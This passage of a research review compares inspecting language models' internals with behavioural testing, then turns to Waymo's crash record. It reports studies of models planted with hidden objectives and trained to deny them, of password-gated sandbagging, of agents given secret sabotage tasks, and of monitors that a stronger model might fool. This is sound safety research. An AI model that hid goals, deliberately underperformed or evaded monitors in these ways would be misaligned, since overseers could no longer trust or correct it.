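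The paper also introduces a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the event, makes plausible variations of them and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁸.

On the same three models, the importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest targets, so they estimated the probability of those targets as zero. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better than the new method because recombination tends to overestimate. A hospital worried about missed warnings might prefer this bias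 if it could handle the false alarms.

These experiments all concern a single word of output, but a harmful reply may run to several paragraphs. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) have extended importance sampling to whole replies. They steer a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then correct for the steering to estimate how often the original model would produce them. This takes far fewer samples than ordinary testing, but each estimate covers only one prompt. Like the tail forecasts from near misses described earlier, it works best for failures that testers already know how to recognise.

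### Reasoning about a network without running it

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since set itself a more general goal. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes a conjecture called the **matching sampling principle**. According to this principle, every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computing. The algorithm must deduce the estimate from the network's structure.

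Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 randomly chosen inputs. A tester would conclude that the average is close to 1. The Center's algorithm would update only those 100 values and keep assuming an average of 0 for the rest until it had a structural reason to expect the same result elsewhere, which knowledge of the mechanism is supposed to provide.

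Researchers could estimate extremely low probabilities if they had the right knowledge of a system's structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Researchers can estimate each probability from a few million samples and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But they need to know that the conditions are independent. Failures in separately written programs, for example, are not independent, because the programs tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs.

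The explanations do not have to be understandable to people. The Alignment Research Center expects that they may be as large and incomprehensible as the networks they explain, with an algorithm processing them instead of a person. Allowing explanations this large avoids Hendrycks's objection that a short explanation must leave things out, but people would then have to trust the algorithm.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the Center's clearest success so far. The researchers studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of network, with random weights. They described the inputs by summary statistics, such as averages, variances and correlations, and calculated how each layer would change those statistics, through to the output, without running any input through the network.

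For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, this method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with a similar amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower, but with eight, the method's most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The method did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%.

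However, a network with random weights has not learned anything. Training gives the weights a structure that these calculations do not capture, and Wu and colleagues think researchers will probably need a record of the training to identify it. Their method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is easy to provide for random numbers but not for patients' messages. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result an early step. The center has also launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

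### Obstacles to a guarantee for large models

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. The units of a neural network can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, and a unit that computes 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. These units can be combined into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a chosen logical formula. A fast way to decide whether any given network can output 1 would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any given formula can be satisfied. Nobody has found a method that is fast for every formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

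Not every trained network is hard to verify, however. Gross and colleagues found a shortcut for theirs because they knew its structure. Without a shortcut, one would have to try every input, which soon becomes impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages 100 items long. Most earlier work on verification addressed an easier task, such as proving that small changes to one input would not change the answer.

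Researchers also need to define precisely what they want to prove. "Gives the largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for "omits an urgent warning" or "has a hidden objective". Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define such events, for instance counting a program as faulty if GPT-4 reports a bug in it. Any guarantee would then be about GPT-4's classifications. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a model more capable than its judge could learn to fool it.

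Even with a good definition, current tools leave much of a large model unexplained. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them. Barez and colleagues also note that a sparse autoencoder finds different features when researchers retrain it from a different random start. Finding no suspicious features is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

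Explanations can also fail on new data. For example, a unit in BERT lost its apparent meaning on a different set of sentences. The problem is worse for rare events, because they depend on activations unlike those used to build the explanation. Parulekar and Liu found that their method sometimes gave estimates that were much too low, most visibly for random strings of hexadecimal characters (the digits 0–9 and letters a–f). They traced these errors to the curve they had fitted to ordinary activations, which did not match the extreme ones.

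### Nanda's argument for using both

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers who explained the addition network, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. He believed that a deceptive model could easily produce the right outputs but that faking its internal processing would be much harder. In May 2025 he argued that people who reason this way hold the two kinds of evidence to different standards, because they take the weaknesses of behavioural testing seriously but overlook equally basic weaknesses in inspection.

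Interpretability is weak at proving that something is absent. An inspector who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. Nanda also mentions superposition and the errors that current tools introduce. He therefore expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to provide high reliability against AI systems far more capable than people. He tentatively defines high reliability as about a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is less sure what might change if large numbers of AI systems took over the research.

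Nanda still thinks inspecting a model's internals is useful, because its errors may differ from those of testing, so even an imperfect check could catch models that the tests miss. He would combine it with stronger behavioural methods, such as editing a model's written reasoning so that the model concludes it is not being tested, or questioning several copies separately and looking for contradictions.

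Nanda and Amodei differ mainly over how reliable inspection could become. Nanda acknowledged that Amodei's essay doesn't quite claim that interpretability is the only reliable route, and Amodei wants to use his scan alongside other methods.

One reply to Nanda suggests a way around the difficulty of proving that something is absent from a model. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Gross and colleagues did something similar on a tiny scale when they removed the part of their networks that responds to the order of the numbers. Average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%.

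Nanda accepted the idea in principle but doubted that it was practical. When researchers rebuild a model's activations from named features, the exact strengths of those features may carry information that the names do not describe, so the supposedly understood part could still contain something harmful. Another participant pointed out that existing explanations address small parts of a model and typically account for only 20% to 50% of those parts. Discarding everything unexplained would therefore probably ruin the model.

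Another reply in defence of inspection is that behavioural methods may be weaker than they seem. Researchers often test them on models that they have given a hidden objective but have not trained heavily to appear harmless. Commercial developers work much harder to make a model's replies sound friendly. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work in the laboratory but fail on a commercial product, whose activations might reveal more than its words. Nanda replied that he had tried to choose methods that could still work after such training, although nobody in the exchange had evidence that they would.

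A researcher in AI control, which aims to keep models safe even if they have harmful goals, agreed with most of Nanda's argument. But he was more doubtful about relying on models' written reasoning, because future models may reason in a form that people can't read. He also said that a developer who finds signs of deception in a model's activations may have trouble convincing anyone else, whereas a record of the model doing something harmful is easier for others to judge.

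## Experiments that compare inspection with testing

If investigators search a commercial model for hidden objectives and find none, nobody can judge how well they searched, because nobody knows whether the model has any. Researchers therefore plant a property of their choice by training an ordinary model further, for example until it habitually promotes one company's medicines. They usually also train it to deny this when asked. Investigators who don't know the property then try to find it, some by questioning the model and others by reading its activations as well. Researchers call a model with a planted property a **model organism**, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

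If the groups are otherwise alike, the difference in their success measures how much inspection adds. The result applies to commercial models only if the planted properties resemble the ones that training produces by accident.

### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues used this design in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score replies during training, and then to conceal this. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

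Seth and Sankarapu count this as a success for inspection, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had no access to data. But access to data is a separate advantage, since someone who can search the training data may find the examples from which the model learned its objective without looking at any activations. To separate the two effects, researchers would need several teams with each kind of access: internals only, data only, both, and neither. Four teams are also too few to rule out luck. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without data access.

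### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues withheld the training data and replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat a search many times without remembering the answer. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. Some copies flattered every user, some favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

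The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions. This gave four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all.

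The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most runs it also had one extra tool. Three of these tools change how the tester gets text from the model:

- in **prefilling**, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue;
- in user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own;
- in text completion, the model continues a plain passage outside the format of a chat.

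Some versions of these tools included a helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and collected the results. At the end of each run the investigator made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
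| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five inspection tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. An activation oracle is a second model that describes activations in ordinary language. On the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

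Inspection did help in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. But prefilling with a helper succeeded in 15. User sampling with a helper also exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, while no inspection tool helped to find it. When the model was made to write the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, like those in its training data. Black-box testing can therefore sometimes reveal part of what access to the training data would have shown.

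These results are weaker evidence for testing than they appear in the table. Without the helper, the three black-box tools did no better than chat, so the helper's varied prompts seem to account for most of the gain. Three of the inspection tools instead read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts brought out the behaviour, there may have been little for these tools to find.

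The investigator also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing out the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder identified features in that model for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same weakness with black-box evidence, so a more capable investigator might get more from both kinds of tool.

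### Secrets and explanations

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted facts rather than habits in language models. One family of models had a secret word, such as "gold", and gave hints about it without writing it. Another followed coded instructions in its prompt, such as an order to reply in Polish, but would not reveal them. A third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A small auditor model was told what kind of secret to look for and then had to guess it.

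When the auditor saw answers to ordinary questions, information from inside the model generally helped the auditor guess the secret. When the questions asked for the secret directly, prefilling worked better. The researchers began the reply with words such as "My secret is:", and the model would often complete the sentence. Prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. The inspection tools helped less, and no method worked well on the secret word.

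Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a question about a secret without using the secret. Its activations during the refusal may therefore hold no trace of it. An inspector has to observe the model while the hidden property is affecting its work. If a hospital's model secretly preferred one company's medicines, its activations from a message about parking would probably contain no sign of that preference.

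Testers in these experiments did well largely because they could get the models to disclose information. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how much a model would disclose. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy's rule used one to four of them. Some copies had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one that cited only irrelevant facts.

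Each investigator saw 10 of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. Some investigators also received the model's explanations or the output of one inspection tool. When the explanations were truthful, they helped at least as much as any inspection tool. When they were missing or false, the best inspection tools raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points.

A formula in the paper shows why the explanations matter so much:

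0 ≤ gain ≤ √(I/2)

Here the gain is the most that a tool could add to a perfect investigator's accuracy, and I is the information the tool gives about the model's decisions beyond what the investigator already has. If the model has truthfully explained its whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. The formula gives only a loose upper limit, since an I of 0.005, less than a hundredth of the information in a coin toss, would allow a gain of 5 percentage points.

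The only tools that helped reliably were those based on gradients, which estimate how much a slight change in each fact would shift the decision. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing also read the model's internals but gave no reliable benefit. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues found that most of these other readings reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them.

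The investigators had the same ten decisions to work from, which makes this comparison fairer than most. But the researchers picked those ten at random. A real tester could choose the inputs, change one fact at a time and see how the decision changes, and so learn much of what the gradients show.

### Finding models that hold back

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden property, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor of a real model has to decide whether it has a hidden property at all, and wrongly reporting one could keep a good system out of use.

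In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) therefore included models that were not sandbagging, which means scoring below their real ability. In the game, held at the UK's AI Security Institute, a team of three or four detectors received five models and their test results. Two of the models sandbagged on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but models of either kind could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead the detectors.

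In the first phase, the detectors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes for deception, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that were not sandbagging. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

The detection team had relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, and the innocent models' odd habits looked suspicious. The team's probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms when models showed those habits, so the team had trouble telling which readings to believe. Inspection produced some of the better evidence in this phase, but they could not check it well enough to act on it.

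In the second phase, the detectors got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on a worked answer from a test and measured whether its score rose. A single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, including the one the detectors had missed. The same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so the detectors' final score was still only two out of five.

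The most effective method was therefore a behavioural test that required access to the weights. This test is more useful for measuring ability than for detecting concealment. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous can train it on an example and record the higher score, without deciding whether it had been holding back. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. It adds that the method may not suit open-ended tasks, where a perfect answer is hard to demonstrate, and replying to a patient is one such task.

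Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. In an easier trial game, black-box methods mostly worked in 40 person-hours, though the detectors again missed a sandbagger. In the harder game, people disguised models on purpose, perhaps more thoroughly than ordinary training would by accident.

### Probes against monitors that read text

A probe takes so little compute to run that it could check every reply a model gives. The probes mentioned earlier, from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies and had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. But a false alarm on 1% of honest replies could make them hard to use where deception is rare. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

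These rates alone do not show what inspection adds, because someone who only read the replies might also have caught many of the lies. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and text-reading monitors as mixed. It lists Parrack and colleagues (2025) among the researchers who found probes at least as effective, and AuditBench among the studies in which access to the model's internals did not help.

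Their own comparison, from October 2026, is one of the most thorough. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false, and trained several kinds of probe on them. They then tested the probes on AI agents that had been given an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else as well, such as sabotage. After each step, they inserted a question like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They set the agent's reply first to "Yes" and then to "No", and used the difference between the probe's two scores as the alarm signal.

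On SHADE-Arena, a collection of tasks, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, another collection, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at the low false-positive rates that practical alarms need. With thresholds that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe for one large agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than Kimi K3, an open-weight model serving as the monitor. The probes also cost far less to run.

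Several features of the experiment favoured the probes. The text monitors could not see the agents' reasoning or their secret instructions, while the activations may have carried traces of both. The researchers partly controlled for this by counting an agent's steps as innocent until it began the secret task. Commercial models might also have been stronger monitors, but their providers' safeguards blocked too many requests. False alarms also add up over a long task. At a rate of 1% per step, an innocent agent that takes 50 steps has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one, if the errors are independent.

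Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried probes on eight models with planted hidden goals. They asked each model whether it had a certain goal, sometimes naming its real goal and sometimes a different one. A model that denies both gives the same answer each time, but only the denial of its real goal is a lie. The probes separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC above 0.9 for five of the eight models. For the other three, the AUCs were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63.

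A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers compared the probability the model gave to admitting that it had been untruthful with the probability it gave to denying it. This method had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the main probe, and needs only grey-box access. The test cases were also fairly clear. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, so the monitor was right on every test case. The probes achieved much of the monitor's performance without using the written reasoning, which would be valuable if future models stop reasoning in readable text.

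### Results that disappointed

Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and Seth and Sankarapu cite several other studies with similar results. One likely reason is that a probe learns from labelled examples of the property in question, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. Autoencoders should therefore be more useful for generating hypotheses, as with the model biased against AI regulation, than for measuring a property that is already defined.

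AxBench, a benchmark for steering, had a similar outcome. According to Konrad and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning outperformed methods based on sparse autoencoders. If the aim is only to change what a model does, prompting or fine-tuning it may work better than adjusting its features.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both detection and correction in a medical setting. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians judged hazardous. The model flagged 65 of the hazards in its replies (45.1%). A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

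The subtraction mixes two different measures. The 45.1% is the share of hazards the model caught, while the AUC also depends on how the harmless cases are scored. The model correctly passed 84.4% of the harmless cases, so its yes-or-no flags would have an AUC of about 65%. The gap between the two AUCs is about 33 points, which is still large.

Some of the probe's score may have come from detecting who wrote each case rather than whether it was hazardous. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only whether a physician had written the case would have an AUC of about 83%. The probe was also trained on the physicians' judgements of 320 cases at a time, while the model answered without any such examples. A classifier trained on the text of the same cases would have been a useful comparison.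 The model's 45.1% may also be too low, because the researchers searched its replies for certain keywords and could have missed warnings that used other words.

Basu and colleagues then tried to use the internal information to improve replies. They included a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that people can adjust.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
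|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Strengthening hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations by activation patching | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Strong steering from "missed" towards "caught" | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method corrected clearly more errors than it introduced, and it left three-quarters of the original errors uncorrected. The result for the sparse autoencoder may not apply to the method in general, because the researchers trained theirs on only 62,662 sets of activations. It also used an average of 1,455 features at a time, so it was far from sparse.

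Despite the failure to correct the model's replies, a hospital could still use the probe to alert a nurse whenever it detected a hazard, leaving the replies unchanged. The hospital would first have to check the probe on its own messages, since only 12 of the real messages in this study were hazardous.

### Who won, and with what help

| Study and task | Better performer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench: identify a planted behaviour | Testing with a helper model | 22.5 points above chat; inspection tools ranged from 6.7 above to 3.8 below on average, depending on how the models were trained |
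| Cywiński and colleagues: extract a secret on direct questioning | Testing, by prefilling | Above 90% success on two of three kinds of secret; inspection helped less |
| Pando, with truthful explanations | Testing, or a tie | No gain from inspection |
| Pando, with missing or false explanations | Inspection, by gradients | 3 to 5 points |
| Taylor and colleagues: find the sandbaggers | Neither | 1 of 5 correct; 2 of 5 after training the models |
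| Hollinsworth and colleagues: detect an agent's secret task | Inspection, by probes | AUC higher by 0.010 and 0.004 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: detect a denied goal | A tie | Median AUC of 0.908 for the main probe and 0.913 for the model's own word probabilities |
| Basu and colleagues: detect medical hazards | Inspection, by a probe | AUC of 0.98 against about 0.65 for the replies |

Testing worked best when investigators could get a model to disclose what it was hiding, while inspection worked best when the model's words were missing or misleading and the inspectors already knew what they were looking for. Each kind of tool found things that the other missed, which gives some support to Nanda's view of inspection as one check among several.

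But the winning side had often received more help. In AuditBench, the helper model wrote prompts for the testers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, but they used general-purpose models as text monitors and just asked them for a suspicion score. Basu and colleagues trained their probe on labelled cases but gave the model none. A fairer experiment would give both sides the same labelled examples, computing budget and time to improve their methods. Pando comes closest, and it found differences of only a few points.

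### Do planted properties resemble natural ones?

Planting a property in a model can make it too easy to find. When researchers train a model on a narrow set of examples, its activations may shift towards the topic of those examples even on unrelated text. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without mixing in ordinary conversation, and the inspection tools worked unrealistically well. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated material and retrained the models, and hardly any method could then extract the word when the models were questioned directly.

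Careless training can also make inspection look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models that gave no explanations. These models had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and the training had damaged their other abilities. They scored 85.7% as high as the original model on a test of conversation and 46.7% as high on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked.

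Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again using a gentler method, which taught each model to prefer one answer over another. This restored most of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. It may therefore have performed poorly in Pando partly because the models were damaged.

Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in a small model, using up to seven training methods for each. They concluded that interpretability "strongly depends on training methodology", as the paper's subtitle states. Wang and colleagues checked 19 of these models and again found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The choice of training method also affects testers. In AuditBench, the average success rate across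 all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

Researchers have only recently begun to check for this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all had measured whether the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the models could still hold an ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues did check whether their models could still follow instructions.

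As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose blending the altered model with the original:

W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁

Here W₀ is the original weights, W₁ is the weights after planting, and q is a number between 0 and 1. A lower q restores more of the model's normal abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers look for a value that keeps enough of both. Wang and colleagues used the method to give models biases that a medical system could plausibly pick up, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Again, an automated auditor's success in finding these biases varied with how well the models had kept their general abilities.

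Even an undamaged model organism may differ from a model that acquired a hidden objective by accident. Developers train commercial models in many stages, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets learned this way might be spread more widely through the network and be harder for their methods to find. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models learned their behaviour directly and did not need to reason about it. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or adapt to whatever the investigators tried.

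A hidden property may also be undetectable until something activates it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to users of the free service. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials. When a free user asked, it flagged only 2%, about its false alarm rate, so an inspector who examined only those conversations would have missed the goal. The researchers suggest that the model may not, in a sense, "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users.

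The experiment closest to a natural test concerns political censorship. Some models developed in China make false statements about sensitive subjects, and researchers did not train them to do so for an experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six such models 90 questions and kept the answers that were clearly true or clearly false. Their probes, trained on other kinds of falsehood, distinguished the two with an AUC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. This is good evidence that probes trained on artificial examples can work on a natural case.

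The researchers knew which answers were false because Claude Haiku 4.5, which does not share the censorship, had scored them. Anyone with access to such a model could therefore have caught these falsehoods by having it read the answers. If a property arose by accident and no outside reader could recognise it, researchers would have no correct answers to score either method against.

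## What systems in use have shown

Records of a system in ordinary use are a third source of evidence. They are also behavioural, but real users supply the inputs, so testers don't have to guess which ones matter. A major drawback is that these records only begin once the system's failures can affect people outside the laboratory.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have produced the longest careful record. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

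| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

At these rates, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the figures were about three and 58. Although three is a small count, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If Waymo's true rate were high enough to cause an average of nine such crashes over this distance, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing three or fewer, and nine would still be 84% below the human figure.

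Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but its researchers, Kusano and colleagues, have published the method and earlier results in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of their papers. Over the first 7.1 million miles, crashes with a reported injury were 80% less frequent than for human drivers, while crashes reported to the police were 55% less frequent. At 56.7 million miles, they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data fit this pattern, with 15 injury crashes of that kind instead of an expected 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes instead of an expected 169.

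Outsiders have reached similar conclusions with other data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own judgement of which Waymo crashes were serious enough for the police to record. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims were 92% less frequent than for drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of the difference.

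### How Waymo builds the human baseline

A comparison like this can go wrong on the human side, because nobody records human driving as fully as Waymo records its own. Waymo must report even slight contact to the federal road safety regulator, and in 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. People seldom report such bumps. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with injuries or inflated airbags, though it also publishes comparisons for minor ones. It constructs the human rate as follows:

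1. It takes police crash records and estimates of total mileage from the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total, just as a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so anyone who compared Waymo's cars with the first figure would make them look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.
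3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes.
4. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, on a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.

The last step is the most open to dispute, because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. Without that step, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate, and the figures for airbags and serious injuries don't use it.

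The mileage data also do not distinguish day from night, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. So the record shows that replacing the present mix of human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries on these streets, but not that the cars drive more safely than a careful person.

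### Deaths, new cities and new software

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate used in *Driving to Safety*, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's total mileage. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in twenty chance of causing none over that distance, and a one in five chance of causing at most one. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, and it does not report deaths separately. Instead, it offers a simulation of fatal crashes reconstructed from one Arizona city. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a behavioural test, and as with other such tests, its cases may not match future ones.

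Evidence is also scarce when a fleet starts in a new city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars in Atlanta had no serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had roughly 1.2. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result. Evidence on less serious injuries builds up faster. By June, Waymo's cars in Atlanta had been in about seven injury crashes, compared with about 56 expected for human drivers.

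Waymo's results in cities where it already operates give some reason to expect success in a new one. The injury rate for human drivers varies more than threefold across the five areas, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's stays between 0.52 and 0.86. But none of these areas has much snow, so the results don't show how the cars would do in a Minneapolis winter. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles.

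A new software version may contain a fault that the old one lacked, which is the problem Littlewood and Strigini described. Waymo pools the miles of all its versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. Comparing successive releases of its data partly makes up for this. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between its March and June 2026 totals. Human drivers would have had roughly eight serious crashes over that distance, while Waymo's total apparently stayed at three. That total could still rise, since Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until it has the police report.

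Waymo's fleet is also large enough that a badly flawed update would soon be noticed. Its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. If an update made them as dangerous as human drivers, they would have a serious crash about every eight days instead of every several months. An increase in deaths alone would take far longer to detect, because human drivers cause only about one death over the distance the fleet drives in 23 weeks.

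None of these figures depends on how the software recognises a pedestrian or decides to brake. This is the clearest case so far of people establishing a system's reliability with little reference to how it works. It comes close to what Shen had in mind, with known inputs, a definite task and a measurable standard of success. The record establishes the reliability of the whole service, which includes staff who advise the cars remotely in confusing situations.

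The crash record could not have justified putting the first driverless car on the road, because it did not yet exist. Waymo says it approves each release through a safety case, a structured argument that draws on tests, simulations and analysis of the vehicle's design. The crash record then shows whether those approvals were sound.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

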